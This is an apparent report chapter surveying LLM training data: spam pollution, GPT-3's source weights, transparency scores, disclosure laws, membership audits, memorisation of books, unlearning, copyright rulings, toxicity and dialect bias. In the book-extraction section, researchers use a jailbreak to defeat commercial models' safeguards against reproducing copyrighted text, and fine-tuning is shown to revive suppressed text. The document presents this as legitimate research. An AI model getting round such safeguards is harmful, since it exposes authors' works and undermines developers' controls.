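The larger percentages, such as the 83% for OSCAR, do not measure the share of Chinese pages that are spam. Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, so this leaves out much ordinary prose and favours the fixed phrases that spam repeats. Their definition of pollution is also broad enough to include the phrase "watch online" and the name of a popular video game. Because they measured all 11 corpora in the same way, the comparison between corpora is more reliable than any single figure, and it suggests that careful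 collection greatly reduces pollution.

They also examined one Chinese sample of Common Crawl for each year from 2021 to 2026. Pollution was 35% in 2021, rose to 63% by 2023, fell back to 35% in 2024 and reached 80% in 2026. With only one crawl per year, it is hard to tell whether the Chinese web changed that much or the crawler reached different sites. Either way, a developer can't assume that a filter tuned on one year's crawl will suit the next. A shared list of banned phrases would not help much either, because 96% of the polluted tokens appeared in only one of the 11 corpora.

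### GPT-3's mixture

Even a perfect audit of a corpus does not show what a model trained on, because developers use some parts more than others. GPT-3 is the best-documented example from a major commercial developer. Brown and colleagues published the size of each of its five sources and the sampling weight, which is the share of training examples drawn from that source. The number of times that training went through a source is then

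times used = total training tokens × sampling weight ÷ tokens in the source.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered version of Common Crawl that held 410 billion tokens. Training therefore used about 180 billion tokens from Common Crawl, or 44% of the filtered text.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus | Share of training | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
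| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.44 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.0 |

The published weights add up to 101% because of rounding. Brown and colleagues' own figures for the last column are 2.9 for WebText2 and 3.4 for Wikipedia. The WebText2 figure does not match their sizes and weights, even allowing for rounding, but the pattern is the same.

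GPT-3's developers weighted the training sources to favour those they considered better, even though this meant repeating some text. WebText2, an enlarged version of the collection of pages linked from Reddit, made up 4% of the corpus but supplied more than a fifth of the training examples. A page in it therefore counted for about eight times as much as a page from Common Crawl. This makes Bender and colleagues' concern about who uses Reddit more important than the size of the collection would suggest. Critics who describe GPT-3 as a product of Common Crawl are right about most of its training text but overlook the part that its developers emphasised.

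Some developers include several copies of their preferred sources in a dataset so that models see them more often during training. EleutherAI did this in The Pile, which largely explains why Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of its documents were duplicates. A similar figure for RedPajama suggests poor cleaning.

Even GPT-3's training data is only partly documented. OpenAI described Books1 and Books2, which together supplied 16% of the training examples, only as collections of books from the internet.

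### What companies disclose about newer models

Later commercial models came with much less information. *Dolma* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its own corpus, surveyed other developers' practices and said of Claude that "we know next to nothing about the pretraining data". Meta had revealed a little more about Llama 2. It had used no data from Meta's own users and had excluded some sites with a lot of personal information, which it did not name. It apparently did not filter the pretraining data for toxicity, preferring to deal with toxic output later in training. But Meta did run a hate-speech classifier over the corpus, and it published the results, along with counts of languages and of words for demographic groups, without releasing the text itself.

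*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 facts about their main model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents.

Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, including its largest public datasets, the name of its web crawler and how site owners can opt out, its use of customers' data, its licensing deals, and the pay and conditions of people who write training examples. Three cover how the company processed the data. The remaining five cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description would let someone else reproduce it.

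The average company scored about 41 out of 100 overall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The averages for data were lower, at 31% for acquisition and 15% for the five properties.

| Company | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
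| Alibaba | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 0 | 0 |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed almost everything about how it obtained its data but nothing about what the data contained. Anthropic described its data and still scored badly. Its system card for Claude 4, the model that Wan and colleagues scored, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and text the company generated itself. The description covers every kind of source but gives no amounts and names no datasets.

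Twelve of the 13 companies published test results, but none of the 13, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Test material often turns up in open corpora, so the results may partly reflect memorization, and readers have no good way to judge how much.

Companies' scores fell from an average of 58 in 2024, partly because Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. Participation fell too. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The index measures disclosure, not the quality of the data. A company could score full marks for a corpus full of abuse, because none of the 20 indicators covers how much abuse or personal data the corpus contains.

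### Reasons for secrecy

Wan and colleagues note that copyright suits discourage companies from being open about their training data, because a list of sources would identify potential plaintiffs.

Competition is another reason for keeping this information private. It has some merit for filtering methods, because the choice of filter affects how good a model is, and a company that has found a better method gains from not sharing it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold facts such as the share of text in each language, which would help a rival very little.

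Some developers also appeal to safety. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety for withholding details of how it had built the dataset. One worry is data poisoning, since an attacker who knew exactly which sites a company collects and how it filters them could plant text more easily. This is a reasonable case for withholding the filter settings and the list of less prominent sites, but it hardly applies to a count of the phone numbers in the dataset. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security for withholding some information, still describe in general terms how they protect their models from theft, so both companies evidently think a summary can be safe to publish even when the details are not.

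Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of index scores that secrecy is mostly a choice. IBM shows that full disclosure is possible, but it sells to businesses and estimates that its scored model cost only about $10 million to build. OpenAI and Google have more to lose from both rivals and lawsuits, though the index doesn't measure how much they would lose.

### Laws that require disclosure

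Since 2025, two laws have begun to limit that choice. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, following a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. A developer must give the broad size of its data and its main languages, name the large public datasets it used, and state whether it used licensed data, user data or text from other models. For pages it crawled itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. It must also describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The obligation took effect in August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

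The domain list would be an advance because a publisher could check it for its own site. Other parts of the template are coarse. The highest size band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", would cover every large 2025 model whose token count is public. The template also has no field for sampling weights. A summary of GPT-3 in this form would name Common Crawl and Wikipedia but wouldn't show that a Wikipedia article was weighted about seven times as heavily as a crawled page.

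California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that includes the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and the dates of collection. They must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. Because the summary is only "high-level", a developer could disclose that its corpus contains personal information without saying how much.

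xAI sued to stop the California law in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued.

### Testing a model from outside

If a company won't disclose its training data, outsiders can try to infer some of it from the model. Most methods work because training lowers a model's loss on the text it has seen. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) sets out three questions an auditor can ask: whether the developer used a particular document, whether it appears to have used a collection as a whole, and which documents in the collection it most likely used.

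The method cuts each document into passages and calculates measures such as perplexity for each. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Because a model may memorize only a few passages of a long book, the method combines the measures so that a strong signal in one passage is not averaged away. It then compares the document's score with those of similar documents that the developer is known not to have used. When testing a list of suspected documents, the auditor sets a limit, such as 10%, on the expected share of flagged documents that were not used in training.

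These guarantees depend on conditions that are hard to meet for a commercial model. The auditor needs the probability that the model gives to each token, which leading companies seldom provide. The method also needs some documents already known to have been used in training or not, and Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply this information. Most importantly, the comparison documents must resemble the suspect ones in every way except their use in training. One of the test collections treats 105 classic books published by 2021 as used and 60 books from 2023 as unused. The classics are also older and more widely quoted, so a model might predict them better even without training on the books themselves.

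*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for whether a model has memorised a document, using only the model's output. The model predicts the next token from the beginning of the document, first alone and then with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to help if the text is new to the model and to interfere if the model has memorised it. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one patent that a small open model had trained on, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

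Only about a tenth of positions change, so the test focuses on 16 promising ones per document. Across 11 open models with known training data, it distinguished datasets used in training from unused ones with an average accuracy score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more familiar approach of asking the models to continue passages word for word scored 0.73.

The test then failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict common text so well that extra context changes few of their answers, in which case the method will get weaker as models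 improve. They also state that this kind of evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used particular data.

Failing to detect a document doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data, since the model may have trained on it without retaining a detectable trace. Even when a test detects a document, it may not identify the source. A model could have learned a newspaper article from a copy on another site. Auditors can also test only for texts they already have. They can check whether a model trained on a certain novel, but they can't use such tests to list the domains in the corpus or measure how much of it is spam.

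Researchers can sometimes infer what a company's data contained from its product. Zhang and colleagues recount that after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers examined its vocabulary and found that many of the longest Chinese tokens were phrases from pornography, gambling and spam. Those phrases must have been common in the text that OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. That text may not have been the training corpus, though, which OpenAI could have cleaned more thoroughly.

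## Memorised text, personal data and copyright

A model's ability to reproduce a document is the strongest evidence that the developer trained on it. Models can reproduce a small part of their training text, including private phone numbers and best-selling novels. This worries people whose personal details are in a corpus and authors whose books are in one. However, some of the most important copyright disputes do not depend on what a model can reproduce.

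### What counts as memorisation

A model has memorised training text if it stores the text and can reproduce it exactly or nearly exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for this. It calls a passage extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces the passage word for word when prompted with some run of k tokens that directly precedes it in the training data, picking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the number from the first four words, it has memorised the number.

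Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, because any fluent writer will produce common phrases. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper (2026) in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation, where the model stores text, from extraction, where it writes that text out. A model may store text that nobody has managed to extract, so extraction tests give a minimum for how much it has memorised.

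A model can correctly answer that Harry Potter goes to school at Hogwarts without having stored a sentence of the novel, because it could have learned this fact from any of thousands of reviews. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote scenes with the right characters and events in different words, and the researchers counted none of this paraphrase as extraction. A chatbot with live web search can quote an article exactly because it has just fetched the page. The text comes from the page, not the model's parameters, so the chatbot could no longer fetch it if the publisher took the page down.

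### Why models store text

Training lowers a model's loss, and for some text the only way to lower it much is to store the text. Grammar does not help a model predict the digits of a phone number, for example. A model that has not stored a seven-digit number has a one in 10 million chance of guessing it, which corresponds to a total loss of about 16. Storing the digits can bring that loss close to zero. Models also store some ordinary prose, even though it is more predictable, and researchers do not fully understand why they store one passage and not another.

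In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini showed that outsiders could recover memorised training text from GPT-2. They checked the model's output by hand and identified about 600 memorised examples, including web addresses, phone numbers and other personal information. These were a tiny part of the 40 gigabytes of training data, but a search by hand could only establish a minimum for how much the model had memorised.

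The 2022 study measured memorisation more systematically, using four GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI had trained them on The Pile, so the researchers could look up what was in the training data. They took roughly 500,000 passages from it, gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage, and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

Larger models memorised more. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages a model could complete. On that trend, the largest model, with 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, would complete about 32 points more. Larger models are also better at guessing, so the team ran the same test on GPT-2 models, which were not trained on The Pile. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model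 of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference must therefore come from memorisation.

The share of passages the models reproduced also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the corpus, up to about 900. The models seldom reproduced passages that appeared only a few times. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it, because the models had memorised some passages with very few copies.

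Longer prompts also revealed more memorised text. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. Someone who already has most of a document can therefore find memorised text that ordinary users are unlikely to come across.

These percentages come from a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with repeated text. They estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of The Pile as a whole, or about 8 gigabytes.

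### Whole books

Copyright cases concern particular works, and an average over a corpus is little evidence about any one of them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore tested 14 models on 200 individual books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers are known to have used for training.

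The team gave the model 50 tokens from closely spaced points throughout each book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token, so it is tiny unless each of them is close to 100%. Even if each token has a probability of 90%, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. For comparison, they tested a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, so coincidence can hardly explain the passages they counted as memorised.

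The table gives the share of two books that lay in passages a model had at least a 1% or a 50% chance of reproducing exactly. All three models had been trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | Same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | Same book, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
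| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The models had memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over its training data. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984*. Models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

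Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce more than isolated 50-token fragments of a book. When Cooper and colleagues gave it the opening few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

Commercial models have safeguards meant to stop them from reproducing memorised text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four such models on 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The most they extracted of *Harry Potter* was 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini or Grok.

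Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, but most combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less. None of the models could reproduce the opening of a novel published in July 2025, after their training. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorised much more. The *Harry Potter* run on Claude cost about $120, more than the price of the book. The run on Gemini cost $2.44, but the result had large gaps.

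Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported high rates of reproduction for many more books. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 further training on published books, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books left out of that training. By their count, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this included every matching run of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper, who worked on both of the earlier book studies, objects that five words are far too few to rule out coincidence, and that the detailed plot summaries in the prompts may have given away some of the wording.

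The paper's breakdown supports this criticism of the headline figure. When the researchers tested models on authors whose work they had not used in the further training, 77% of the matched text lay in runs of five to nine words, and less than 6% in runs of 50 or more. But runs of 50 or more words in GPT-4o's output covered 69% of the children's novel *Coraline*, and Cooper accepts that the longest runs are genuine reproduction.

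Liu and colleagues also searched for the source of the text in two corpora derived from Common Crawl, which together hold more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the reproduced passages longer than 150 words appeared in neither corpus, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirated collection. The search looked for exact matches, so it would have missed copies with small differences. Still, models probably memorised whole books mainly from book files that developers had added to their web text, rather than from web pages.

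### Removing a person's data

People may want their phone number or an old accusation removed from a model, and European law often entitles them to have personal data erased. Erasing data from a model is harder than deleting a record from a database, because the model doesn't store each page in a known place. Training on a page slightly changes a vast number of parameters, and every later page changes them again, starting from the values that the earlier changes produced, so nobody can simply subtract the effect of one page afterwards.

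The only sure way to remove a page from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. For a large model, this could cost many millions of dollars, and the next removal request would require another run. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text. It is hard to show that these methods have removed the information and not just made it harder to extract.

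Liu and colleagues tested both versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta released, a pretrained model and an assistant. The pretrained model reproduced a lot of text from the test books, and the assistant reproduced very little. After further training on one novelist's books, the assistant reproduced most of that text again. The researchers' measure is disputed, but they used it for all the versions. The result shows that a model can stop reproducing text in normal use and still have it stored. It does not show that unlearning fails, because Meta's post-training was not an attempt to unlearn these books.

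A company can also block a name or number with a filter on the model's output. This is quick, but it works only on the company's own service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

Masking personal data before training is more reliable for the data it covers. A program replaces each email address, for example, with a placeholder, so the model can train on the rest of the page without memorising the address. FineWeb's builders masked email and IP addresses this way. But masking programs, like the searches that count personal data in a corpus, tend to miss details without a fixed format, such as names. Broader masking would also remove useful information. Masking every name would hide the names of politicians and scientists as well as private people, and masking every phone number would hide those of hospitals and crisis lines.

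Developers could also use differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. Carlini and colleagues note that it generally needs much more computation and produces worse models. It also offers little protection for text that appears many times in the training data, because it limits the effect of each copy separately.

Developers have to set up masking and differential privacy before training. Someone who discovers a problem in a released model can only use unlearning or output filters, or ask the developer to retrain it. Privacy regulators in Italy and Canada have investigated ChatGPT.

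### Copying in order to train

Developers have to copy text to train on it, whether or not the model memorises any. In the United States, they defend this copying as fair use, which allows some use of copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, which it is if it gives the material a new purpose or meaning.

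Technology companies argue that they could not build competitive models without copyrighted material, and that their systems transform it into something new. Copyright owners object that models trained on their work produce rival material, which could cost them their income.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers on the use of copyrighted books for training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the narrower ground that the 13 authors had not produced enough evidence that its Llama models harmed the market for their books. He stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. He thought that authors in other cases might win by showing that a model floods the market with competing books, even if it reproduces none of their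 text.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors gave the court strong evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Some of the authors might have been able to provide it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the authors suing Meta, though almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

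*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* had the opposite outcome, though it involved no memorised text. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it, Ross used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had obtained them through another company after being refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted...*. In February 2025, a judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported.

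Ross appealed, calling its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross on September 29, 2026. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best" in its opinion, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* (2026). Ross had never shown the headnotes to its customers, but the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a product that competed with Westlaw.

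This was the first appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. The court emphasised that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens chatbot developers too. The ruling does weaken one of their defences, because it shows that a developer can lose even if its system never outputs the copied text. But Ross used the headnotes to do the same job as the product they came from. A chatbot trained on a novel is a much less direct substitute for it, so developers can still argue that their use is transformative. The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind the California courts hearing many of the cases against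 AI companies.

Training on copyrighted work without a licence may also harm a potential market for training data. The judge who first ruled against Ross wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). On this view, a developer harms copyright owners by not paying for a licence, even if it takes no readers from them. Developers can object that the argument is circular, because owners lose licence fees only if the law already required a licence.

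US courts had not settled how copyright applies to AI training as of November 5, 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The cases *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross* concerned books and legal summaries. The courts did not decide in any of them whether a developer may train on an ordinary web page that its owner made public.

### Pirated sources

Alsup also ruled in *Bartz* that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", though it might not have used them all for training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before a trial could set the damages, which might have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The settlement cost far more than a ruling against its training on the plaintiffs' few books would have.

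A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books...* (2026), and copyright owners have filed claims for about 91% of them. Some authors objected that the sum was too small or that the settlement wrongly excluded certain copyright owners. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objections. Some authors and publishers had opted out and are suing Anthropic separately.

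The ruling on training is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other judges, so Anthropic overstates its force in saying that it "remains the law today". The settlement did not change the ruling, so the $1.5 billion was not the price of training on books. A developer that had bought and scanned every book would not have faced this claim. Liu and colleagues report that Anthropic later acquired and scanned millions of printed books.

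The piracy claims also suited a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, because a court can determine which books were in Anthropic's library for the whole list at once. Memorisation has to be established separately for each book and each model, and Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions suit such claims badly.

### Whether a model contains copies

Memorisation matters most when a court decides whether a model's outputs, or the model itself, are unlawful copies. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that models consist of large strings of numbers and "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google said "there is no copy of the training data" in the model. Authors and other plaintiffs have described models as giant copying machines that store and recombine their works.

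The book experiments contradict both accounts. Llama 3.1 70B evidently stored *Harry Potter* as numbers, much as a computer stores a novel as a file. But it stored almost nothing of most of the books in the same test, although it had trained on them.

A German court has gone further than any American one. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a lawsuit over song lyrics filed by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that both the lyrics ChatGPT produced and the lyrics memorised in the model could be infringing copies. The ease of producing the lyrics with simple prompts also mattered to the ruling. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues described the case in January 2026.

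If American courts took the same view, anyone who distributed an open-weight model might be distributing a copy of every book it had memorised. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and a court could order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model. Developers could still plead fair use, especially for a model that stayed on their own computers and rarely reproduced memorised text. They could also argue that a person who uses hundreds of prompts to extract a book bears some of the responsibility. Cooper adds that evidence of memorisation does not by itself show that people would use the model's copy instead of buying the book (market substitution).

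Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, and suggest that lawmakers might protect developers from ruinous damages. But they think lawmakers may be less willing to protect developers who knowingly made memorisation more likely, for example by including extra copies of particular books in the training data.

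## Abuse, stereotypes and uneven language coverage

A chatbot may insult its user, politely suggest a worse job for someone who writes in African American English than for someone who writes in standard English, or answer badly because its training data contained little text in the user's language. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) puts these problems, which are often all called "bias", in separate categories. The distinction is useful because a remedy for abuse can leave stereotypes in place and make the service worse for some groups.

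### Abusive output

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) published the best-known early measurements in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from an open copy of WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half. They scored the continuations with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

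Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, and GPT-2 did about the same. With 25 attempts per prompt, a model that wrote something toxic only 2.7% of the time after every harmless prompt would also reach 50%. The team deliberately picked many toxic sentences, so the test does not represent ordinary use.

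The abuse came at least partly from the training text. About 4.3% of WebText's documents scored as toxic, and at least 40,000 of its documents were pages that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted. To test the connection, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. Training on non-toxic documents reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 23%, while training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. When they instead blocked the model from using any word on the list that C4's builders had used as a filter, the share fell only from 48% to 43%.

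Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity. Its scores also matched the researchers' judgements less closely for GPT-2's output than for web pages.

These percentages do not apply to today's assistants, which have had post-training and can refuse requests. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Enkrypt AI, cites earlier research showing that post-training has reduced openly toxic output. It is harder to say by how much. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and found the coverage of social impacts sparse and often superficial.

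### Stereotypes triggered by dialect

A model that never insults anyone may still associate some groups with bad qualities. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for this without mentioning race. The researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then recorded how likely the models were to complete a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" with various adjectives.

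For each adjective x, they compared the probabilities for the two versions of a tweet and averaged over all the tweets:

association = average of ln [ p(x | African American English) ÷ p(x | standard English) ].

A score of zero means the dialect made no difference. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the original and 1% after the translation, that pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

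The five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans surveyed in 1933 and 1951 had also put these three among their top five for African Americans. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively. No court decides cases like this, but some employers use software to screen applicants' social media posts.

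A general bias against non-standard writing does not seem to explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither comparison adequately explained the stereotypes.

When the researchers instead asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". To see what post-training had contributed, the team compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. Those triggered by dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

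Hofmann and colleagues suggest that models learn the stereotypes from web text, which contains both open racism and subtler material, such as parodies of African American speech. Developers recognise open racism and filter it out or train against it, but they have no comparable step for prejudice about dialect. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not train models with and without the parodies, so the evidence for it is weaker than Gehman and colleagues' evidence that models learn abuse from the corpus.

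### Later tests of hidden bias

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general pattern in three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The researchers asked the models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, using 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had also used. They measured the gap as the average difference in rating divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When a model saw one tweet at a time, the gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulate" and below 0.2 for "determination".

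The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking for this kind of comparison.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. Naming it increased bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model when they compared two tweets, but reduced bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets one at a time. The studies also differed in that Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet's dialect and asked about the tweet. A model could have learned to speak well of African Americans and still give lower ratings to tweets in the dialect.

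*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which Hofmann co-wrote, isolated the effect of post-training better, though it tested word associations instead of dialect. It compared two versions of Llama 3 70B that had the same pretraining. When the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things, the pretrained model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the post-trained one 8.1%. When they asked the models to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the pretrained model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the post-trained one 91.4%, compared with 50% for random matching.

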